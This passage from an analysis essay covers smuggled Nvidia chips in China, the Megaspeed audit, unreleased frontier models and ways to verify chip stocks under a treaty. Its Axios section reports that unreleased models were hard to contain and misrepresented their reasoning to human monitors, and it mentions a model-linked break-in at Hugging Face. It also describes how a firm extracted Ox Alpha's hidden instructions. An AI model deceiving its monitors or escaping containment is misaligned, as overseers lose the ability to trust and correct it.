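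Bloomberg had already reported on restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) summarises its evidence of a smuggling network, and *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes how Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, to Gigabyte. According to Grunewald, financing documents also indicate that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

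Outsiders can sometimes detect a chip over a network without knowing where it is. Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 banned B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not establish their physical location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

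Nvidia responded to Lava's finding by calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is small compared with Nvidia's sales and is about 3% of the world's total AI compute, but it is about a third of China's AI compute.

### What the involvement of Chinese intelligence would change

American officials suspect that China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, has an interest in this trade. The ministry has made acquiring advanced chips a priority, according to a New York Times report published by The Straits Times (2026) on November 23. People familiar with the American intelligence said that Alice Huang was in contact with a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that her business partner Kang Wei worked with the ministry. The evidence reportedly includes shipping records that show their role in a network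 of Southeast Asian companies, among them Megaspeed.

Neither of them responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. President Donald Trump and others have questioned whether she was spying. Megaspeed says she left the company on August 30, 2025. American officials are still trying to establish how far the two worked with Chinese intelligence. Contact with an intelligence officer does not show that the ministry organised any shipments.

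If it did organise them, the detection rate Epoch AI uses may be too high. A tax evader or a dishonest executive usually has to hide evidence without help, whereas an intelligence service can provide false identities, warn its partners about investigations and pressure Chinese witnesses. At a detection rate of 10%, the rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100e instead of 610,000. On the other hand, American spies pay more attention to a foreign intelligence service than to an ordinary smuggler.

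### The Megaspeed audit

Megaspeed is the subject of the best-documented attempt to check physically whether chips are where their owner says they are. The company, founded in 2023, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that both Epoch AI and Grunewald cite. After The New York Times published its suspicions about the company in October 2025, Senator Cotton's office asked the Commerce Department to investigate it.

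Late in 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request. It counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Even that count may be too high. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia then visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further, saying the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

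Storage in warehouses could plausibly explain much of the gap, since a company can receive servers before it has the buildings and electricity to run them. But AI chips lose value quickly, so Megaspeed had a strong reason to install them and rent them out. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 50,000 were in storage, because Nvidia has not published its second count or a list of serial numbers to compare with its sales.

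The number of chips Megaspeed should have is also in doubt. Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Other suppliers may have sold it those chips. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang told two congressional committees that he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*).

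That summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which is plainly hostile to Huang, but CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* also describes nearly 12 hours of similar answers. Huang said that Nvidia's general counsel was responsible for checking customers, so the company may well have the figure. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of smuggling, but he no longer denied that it happens. He maintains that Nvidia followed the law and did not sell restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them to China.

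Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day of the inspection, and they could be moved afterwards. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim, which The Information attributed to unnamed sources, that smugglers installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited until they had passed inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China for DeepSeek. Alleyne (2025) reported in *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* that Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched".

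In the rough calculation with a 25% detection rate, the estimate of all smuggling is about 790,000 H100e if all 50,000 chips went to China, and about 430,000 if none did. Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, before Nvidia's claim to have found nearly all of the 50,000 chips became public. New evidence may come from Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, and that the authorities have charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

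### Chips that China rents abroad

The 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find at Megaspeed may be just as useful to Chinese developers as smuggled ones. Grunewald explained in November 2026 that a Chinese company can generally rent restricted chips abroad legally, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Epoch AI therefore leaves rented chips out of its estimate. By ChinaTalk's count, China rents more than twice as many H100e abroad as smugglers have brought into the country. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute.

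A customer using chips abroad does not need to send anything sensitive over the internet. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the story. If it is accurate, a complete count of the chips in China would have missed all the compute used to build those models.

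Rented chips are easier to count than smuggled ones because their owner has no need to hide them. The owner also knows who the customer is and can see how long each job runs, and the US government could press the owner to end the contract. A government therefore has good reasons not to run a secret project on rented chips. The main difficulty for outsiders is finding out who controls the owner. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, a chip rental company, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said that most of the directors lived in China. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If a Chinese parent company does control Megaspeed, the rentals could break American rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

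### What the smuggled chips could do

Suppose someone gathered all 660,000 H100e in one place and trained a single model for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

6.6 × 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 operations

That is more than six times the compute of the politician's imagined rival with 100,000 H100s. But nobody could actually use the smuggled chips this way, since they belong to many owners in different places. During training, chips have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections between them. A developer can divide a run among several sites, but it needs control of all of them and good links from one to the next. The size of the largest group therefore matters more than the national total:

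| Chips working together | H100e | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One large grey market order in 2024 | 2,000 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Servers that The New York Times traced | 3,500 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Chips missing from the first Megaspeed audit | 111,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| All the servers in the Supermicro case | 141,000 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's median for all smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
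| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | 4.1 × 10^27 |

The leading American companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so it is better to compare smuggled chips with the largest data centre than with the largest training run. All the chips smuggled into China in two years have a little over half the capacity of the largest American data centre.

Small groups of chips can still matter. The grey market order of 2,000 chips is almost the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek said it trained V3. Scattered chips are useful for work that does not need a big cluster, such as answering users' questions, running small experiments or generating training data. A country could speed up a frontier project by moving that work onto its smuggled chips and keeping its largest legal cluster free for training.

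Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China vary widely, but estimates of China's total compute vary less. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The upper total is less than twice the lower one, even though the smuggling estimates differ by a factor of more than five. The world total was about 22 million. To have secretly matched American compute by then, China would have needed far more smuggled chips than Epoch AI considers plausible.

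A claim that China has 100,000 hidden H100s is much harder to dismiss, since even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling is almost three times that. But to train a frontier model on them, their owner would have to put most of them in one building, with roughly as much power as the ones Epoch AI finds in satellite images.

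## How far unreleased models may run ahead of released ones

Public rankings compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. They leave out unreleased models because outsiders cannot test them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a model stronger than any it offered to customers. In November, people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI told a reporter that both companies had unreleased models far ahead of their public ones.

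### Why developers hold models back

Some delay before release is routine. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it gave Claude Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, to its own staff before customers. Before a release, the company also runs the tests reported in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks.

Safety concerns can lengthen the delay before a model's release. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release until safeguards were ready, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then released the next version in two configurations, Fable 5 for anyone and Mythos 5 by invitation only. The system card attributes this to the model's "powerful capabilities" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees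 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

Developers also train models they never mean to sell. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many "exploratory versions" for research. A model that needs many chips for each answer might be worth running for a few hundred researchers but too expensive to offer to millions of customers. Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can study it and train their own models on its answers.

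Outsiders can rarely tell why a developer has not released a model. A developer may consider one model too dangerous to sell and another too weak to be worth selling, and neither would appear in any ranking. The fact that a company has unreleased models is therefore not evidence that they are better than its released ones.

### How delays distort comparisons

If a developer releases each model three months after finishing it, today's public benchmarks show what the developer could build three months ago. The faster the progress, the more this delay hides. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, a three-month delay hides an improvement of about 41%. If progress speeds up and the measure doubles every three months, the same delay hides an improvement of 100%.

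Comparing two rivals involves two such delays. Call the distance between a developer's best unreleased model and its best released one its internal lead, measured in months of progress. Then:

true gap = gap between released models + leader's internal lead − rival's internal lead

The US government's testers at CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best models. If the leading American developers' unreleased models were three months ahead of their released ones, and DeepSeek's were one month ahead, the true gap was ten months. If those leads were reversed, the gap was six months. For DeepSeek to have secretly caught up, its internal lead would have to be eight months longer than the Americans'. A government that wanted to hide its strength might arrange that, but a company competing for customers would have little reason to release a model so much weaker than its best.

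### Model 2

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report describes two internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic had no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

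In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays several scores from the report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, from April, and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

The lead looks larger on the research test, but Mythos 5 scored lower on that test than its predecessor, even though Anthropic had called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained". Either the test measures something narrower than general ability, or its scores vary by several points for other reasons. Anthropic described Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

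Mowshowitz suspects that the broader index understates Model 2, and that for internal work the model is several releases ahead. His reason is that Anthropic compared Model 2 with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was very big. But Anthropic wrote that Model 2's improvement was *smaller* than that jump, which gives only an upper limit on the improvement. The published figures are consistent with an internal lead of about a month or somewhat longer.

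Anthropic also has trouble measuring the lead. It wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, a better model has little room to score higher. Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, its threshold for serious concern about automated research, but was less confident of this than before.

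The public also learned all this late, because the report came out 30 days after the end of the period it covers. Opus 5 was still internal on July 15, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated July 24, so the model was already on sale by the time anyone could read about Anthropic's models as of mid-July. Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months. If the next one comes six months after the last, a model finished on July 16 could stay undisclosed for seven months, unless Anthropic issues an update in between.

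There are hints about stronger unreleased models in the wording of other documents. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with every model it had trained. But when it introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that they had the strongest hacking abilities "of any model we have released". That would still be true if Anthropic had a stronger model in-house, though the wording doesn't show that such a model existed.

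Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under a policy it wrote for itself and can change. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May, according to Anthropic's log of changes (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. One revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report.

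### What METR could see

An outside group did review part of the February report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the group lists what Anthropic showed it privately:

- the questions in a staff survey, and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers
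- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research
- an internal review of the report
- examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made

METR also drew on its earlier review (2026) of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. For that review, Anthropic gave METR five passages that are not in the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions.

This access mattered most for the survey, Anthropic's main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% had to give the same answer.

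Five of the 16 participants at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which a reader of the public report could not have discovered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

In the summary of its original review (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It based that agreement mostly on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research after months of use. The evidence from use exists only because Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so a reviewer of Model 2 would not have it.

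METR began its review on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. A veto would probably have attracted attention, because Anthropic had allowed METR to tell people that a review was under way.

Developers can agree to give outside evaluators broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

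### The Axios report

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said the models were hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

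Mills doesn't name any models or give test scores. She also doesn't say how many of her sources had used the models themselves, or how many worked at each company. Two dozen sources is a lot for a report of this kind, but colleagues who attend the same meetings may be repeating the same impressions.

The phrase "far more powerful" is also unclear. In August Anthropic had called Model 2 only "somewhat" more capable than Mythos 5. The sources may have meant newer models, because more than four months had passed since the period the August report covered. They may also have been comparing internal models with the ones everyone can use, or exaggerating.

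Some people read such claims as marketing. A company that says its secret product is too powerful to sell is also telling investors how good its technology is, and Anthropic had recently listed its shares. Some critics had already asked, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, whether it was lying about what the model could do. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought it safe to assume that the company's account was legitimate.

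Marketing explains the Axios report poorly. The sources accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks and feared that those executives would put profit ahead of safety. A company probably wouldn't want customers to hear that it could not control its models. Anthropic's August report was also awkward for the company, because it disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. Still, employees can sincerely believe that their model is extraordinary and be wrong about how far ahead it is.

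In the replies Mills quotes, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirms or denies that its internal models are far ahead of its released ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays in training a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### What a proof can show

Mills does point to one kind of evidence that outsiders can check. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 150 years to prove this conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Anyone with enough training can check the proof without having access to the model or trusting Anthropic.

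Some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. Such a solution sets a lower bound on what its producer can do, if there was no easier way to get it. Any computer can factor 8,051 by trying all the possible divisors, whereas generations of mathematicians have looked for an easier way to settle the Riemann hypothesis and failed.

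Strictly speaking, the lower bound applies to the mathematician, the model and their computing power together. The proof does not show how much the mathematician guided Claude or how many attempts failed first. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 99% chance in 5,000. Readers of the finished proof cannot tell such a model from one that would succeed every time. The same problem affects Mills' other example, an unreleased OpenAI model that helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The model is very reliable if it solved 300 of the 500 problems OpenAI tried it on, but not if it solved 300 of 50,000.

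A model's mathematical proof is weak evidence of its other abilities. In mathematics, a developer can check each attempt and discard the wrong ones, so a model with a low success rate may still be useful. Nobody can quickly check a plan for a military campaign or a decision about which experiments to fund, so a model that was right once in a thousand times would be worthless for those tasks, even if it had proved a famous theorem.

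The proof also does not set an upper bound on how far unreleased models may be ahead of released ones. Anthropic chose what to present, and it may have stronger results from the same model, or a better model, that it did not mention.

Accidents can provide evidence about unreleased models that no developer chose to publish. According to Mills, such models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in sets a lower bound on the intruder's hacking ability, and the victim can examine its own records, so this evidence would be hard to dismiss as marketing. But victims may not know which model attacked them unless the developer admits it.

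Public evidence of a model's abilities is most useful when its developer wants to be believed. A state with a secret project would not publish its model's mathematical proofs, so the absence of published proofs of famous theorems by Chinese models is weak evidence about what a hidden Chinese model could do.

### Ox Alpha, a model without an owner

With the Riemann proof, outsiders knew who owned the model but could not use it. The situation was reversed in August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that it was free, could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and came from an anonymous provider that kept every prompt.

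Since anyone could test Ox Alpha, its performance soon became fairly clear. The early excitement was based on ten tasks, according to TIC's en la Web's *Ox Alpha te regala un modelo de IA de primera fila* (2026). On the full set of 113, it scored about 63%, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten tasks are too few to rely on, because a model that can do 63% of such tasks has a 22% chance of getting at least eight right.

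Ox Alpha's origin was harder to establish. Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, reports that many people suspected the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), while others thought the model might be Microsoft's. One Reddit post argued that it could not be Chinese, and another claimed "high confidence" that it was. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes how the firm got the model to reveal its hidden instructions by asking how many words the previous message contained. The instructions only told the model to say that an undisclosed organisation had developed it. DEJAN then used a file compressor to measure similarities in text. Compressors store repeated patterns once, so two similar texts take up less space when compressed together. The result pointed to Z.ai's GLM models.

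Late on August 26, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash and released the model's weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The day before, Euronews' *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) had linked the model to fears that China would overtake the United States. At that point, nobody outside the project could be sure that the model was Chinese.

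Z.ai also said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test, but did not name them, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports. Users cannot check this claim, because the same model gives much the same answers on any chip. They can get a rough idea of how much compute the test required. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token. By August 25, after about five days, the model had processed 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter:

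2 × 18 × 10^9 × 23.2 × 10^12 ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations

At 40% utilisation, about 4,800 H100s could do that in five days. The provider claimed capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, which by the same calculation would take about 104,000 H100s. So the traffic on OpenRouter demonstrated less than 5% of the claimed capacity. Both chip counts are rough. Chips that serve users often run below 40% utilisation, which would raise the counts, while storing and reusing work on repeated text would lower them.

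No Chinese developer seems to have published a policy on how long it holds back finished models. The clearest evidence is Z.ai's practice. It tested an early version of GLM-5 anonymously in February under the name Pony Alpha, and with Ox Alpha it waited six days between the anonymous test and the announcement. Six days is only a lower bound on the delay, since Z.ai must have finished a working version before August 20. It is also a poor guide to what a military laboratory would do, because Z.ai was testing a product it wanted people to use.

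### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws in the United States and Europe require some disclosure, but the public receives only part of it:

| Rule | Main disclosure | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework | Public |
| | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | California Office of Emergency Services |
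| | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Public |
| | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | New York State |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Evidence for annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Auditors |
| EU code of practice, signed voluntarily by developers | Risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market | European Commission |

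Of these duties, California's summaries deal most directly with models that never leave the developer. But they go to an emergency agency, and a summary of risks need not include test scores. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in documents separate from its Risk Reports. The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic's own policy called for a report.

The European rules depend mainly on a model reaching the market. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a developer that has signed the code must finish its risk assessment two weeks before its model reaches the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, including for refusing to let it evaluate a model. But CMS was unsure whether these rules applied to Mythos while Anthropic was withholding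 it from general release. The EU's AI Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might cover a developer that used an unreleased model to write software for European customers.

Reporting deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information about several cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says the earliest took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

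A foreign rival, such as a Chinese laboratory, can avoid filing under these laws by selling nothing in California or Europe, and American states cannot inspect a Chinese government project. Chinese officials can read about Model 2 in Anthropic's report, but American officials need a spy, a leak or China's consent to learn about an unreleased Chinese model.

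## How inspectors could look for undeclared chips and data centres

Some researchers think rival states could agree to make their AI capabilities checkable, because even states that distrust each other may prefer mutual inspection to guessing. Unlike Iraq, which had to accept inspections after losing a war, these states would have to negotiate any right to inspect.

In such an agreement, the prover is the party that shows it is telling the truth, and the verifier is the party that checks. The United States and China would each play both roles. Declared compute means the chips and data centres whose existence and use the prover has reported to the verifier, and all other compute is undeclared.

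*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into several tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared chips did the work the prover reports and that the resulting models have the promised properties. It must also rule out undeclared work in known data centres, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The other checks achieve little without this last one, because a country whose million declared chips were perfectly monitored could still use another million elsewhere.

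How hard the search is depends on how small a stock the treaty forbids. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a much stricter treaty, which would ban any group of chips above 16 H100e outside monitored sites. That is two ordinary servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach that number:

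10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly break the ban by itself. But satellites cannot detect something as small as two servers, so the verifier could enforce the limit only with very good records of where chips went.

### Ways to find a hidden site

Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police in the member states look for existing chips. They list methods that range from suppliers' records to challenge inspections, in which a verifier demands entry to a place that the host has not declared. Baker and colleagues add interviews with staff. Each method would miss something:

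| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' records | How many chips each buyer received | Smuggled chips and unrecorded production |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspect building holds AI chips | Buildings that nobody suspects |
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Small sites and ones that resemble other industry |
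| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady use of electricity | Small sites and ones with an apparently innocent use |
| Cameras in declared data centres | Chips leaving the building | Chips that never entered it |
| Open sources | Announcements, permits and job advertisements | Projects in countries that control publication |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Knowledge of people inside the project | Projects with few and loyal staff |
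| National intelligence | Messages, documents and informants' reports | Whatever the agencies fail to penetrate |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than their main methods. They have more confidence in three methods that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these soon, because the methods need no new technology and have precedents. But it is unclear how effective they are, and other countries can't easily check a state's intelligence.

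Whistleblower programmes work better when more people know the secret. Suppose each member of a hidden project has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 1,000 members then has a 14% chance of staying secret for the year, while one with 100 members has an 82% chance. Iraq's weapons scientists had used much the same argument against hiding their programmes. As AI systems do more of the research, a project may need fewer people, which would reduce the chance of a leak.

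Combining the methods should raise the detection rate, but by less than it would if they were independent. For example, a state that staffed its project only with loyal people would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Challenge inspections also depend on the other methods, because inspectors need a reason to choose one building over another, a problem Blix also had in Iraq.

### Why follow chips instead of buildings

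Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect more from tracking the chips. Their reasons are that:

- better methods of distributed training will let many data centres work together as if they were one
- covert data centres may be hard to detect
- chips are closer than buildings to what a treaty would regulate, which is AI development
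- the chip supply chain is narrow, so inspectors can watch it

The first two reasons also cast doubt on how much today's satellite searches show. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers would keep using a few very large sites if nothing restricted frontier training. A state secretly breaking a ban would have reason to divide the work among smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and by its conversion, 5,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each would need less than 9 megawatts. A detection rate measured on today's data centres would therefore overstate the share of secret sites that a search under a treaty would find.

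Chips are easier to track than data centres because they come from only a few factories. A verifier who monitors those factories doesn't need to guess which of a country's thousands of warehouses might contain a data centre. But this works only for chips that leave the factory after monitoring begins. Inspectors would have to find older chips and then keep them under watch. They can also use buildings to check the records. If satellite images show rows of new cooling towers in a province where a register lists no AI chips, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

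Scher and Thiergart note that export controls would also help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part. This depends on the controls working, because smuggling moves chips to places where nobody has agreed to inspections.

### A chip's record from factory to scrap

The most detailed proposal for such a system is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026. The group, which earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040.

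Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A would keep a record of each chip, starting at the factory. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell a chip. The post compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also track a product from a registered factory to its customer.

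At the factory, inspectors could record each finished chip's serial number. When the chip reached a data centre, they would check its number against the factory list. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors then count the chips in the building and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves. If a chip failed or its owner replaced it, the inspectors would have to see it destroyed before they closed its record. Otherwise the owner, like Iraq, would have to prove a destruction that nobody had witnessed.

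At any point, the verifier could then do the same kind of audit as in Iraq:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips found − chips destroyed under supervision

Suppose a factory has made 100,000 chips. Inspectors find 96,000 in declared data centres and have watched workers destroy 3,000. The other 1,000 are unaccounted for, but the inspectors know their serial numbers and who last held them. The inspectors in Iraq had no such leads on the 6,500 missing bombs.

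The United States already requires some of the paperwork. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration issued rules in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to verify their customers' identity much as banks do, show that those customers check their own customers, and certify that the chips are physically secure. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

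These rules mainly concern who receives a chip, not where it is later. In May, CNAS (2026) was still recommending location verification to keep chips from unauthorised users. Nvidia had to send people to count servers to account for Megaspeed's chips.

### Chips that report their own location

A chip could report its location without a visit. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world contact a chip and measure how long it takes to answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay puts a limit on the distance:

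greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives an answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer. Answers to several servers narrow the area. Real network signals are slower than light, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, so the method can show that a chip is in a certain region but not in which building. This imprecision is an advantage for some owners, who might accept a treaty that revealed a chip's general location but not one that revealed its address.

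The server also has to identify which chip answered. Each chip would contain a private key, a secret number it uses to sign its answers. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. The signature proves only that the answer came from a holder of the private key, so the chip's reported location could be false if someone extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. A smuggler might lack the skill to defeat the protection, but under the treaty it would have to withstand governments with large budgets and good engineers.

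Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that security features built into chips have severe problems, including that one party may distrust the supplier. American inspectors might doubt a key that Huawei put in a chip, and Chinese inspectors might doubt one from Nvidia. Some existing chips may be too insecure to use and would need replacing, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could add a second processor to others.

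If a chip stops responding, someone may have moved it, or it may have broken down or lost its connection. Inspectors can use location reports to decide where to go, but they still need to visit. The reports also don't cover chips built without location reporting, which today include most of the chips a state might hide.

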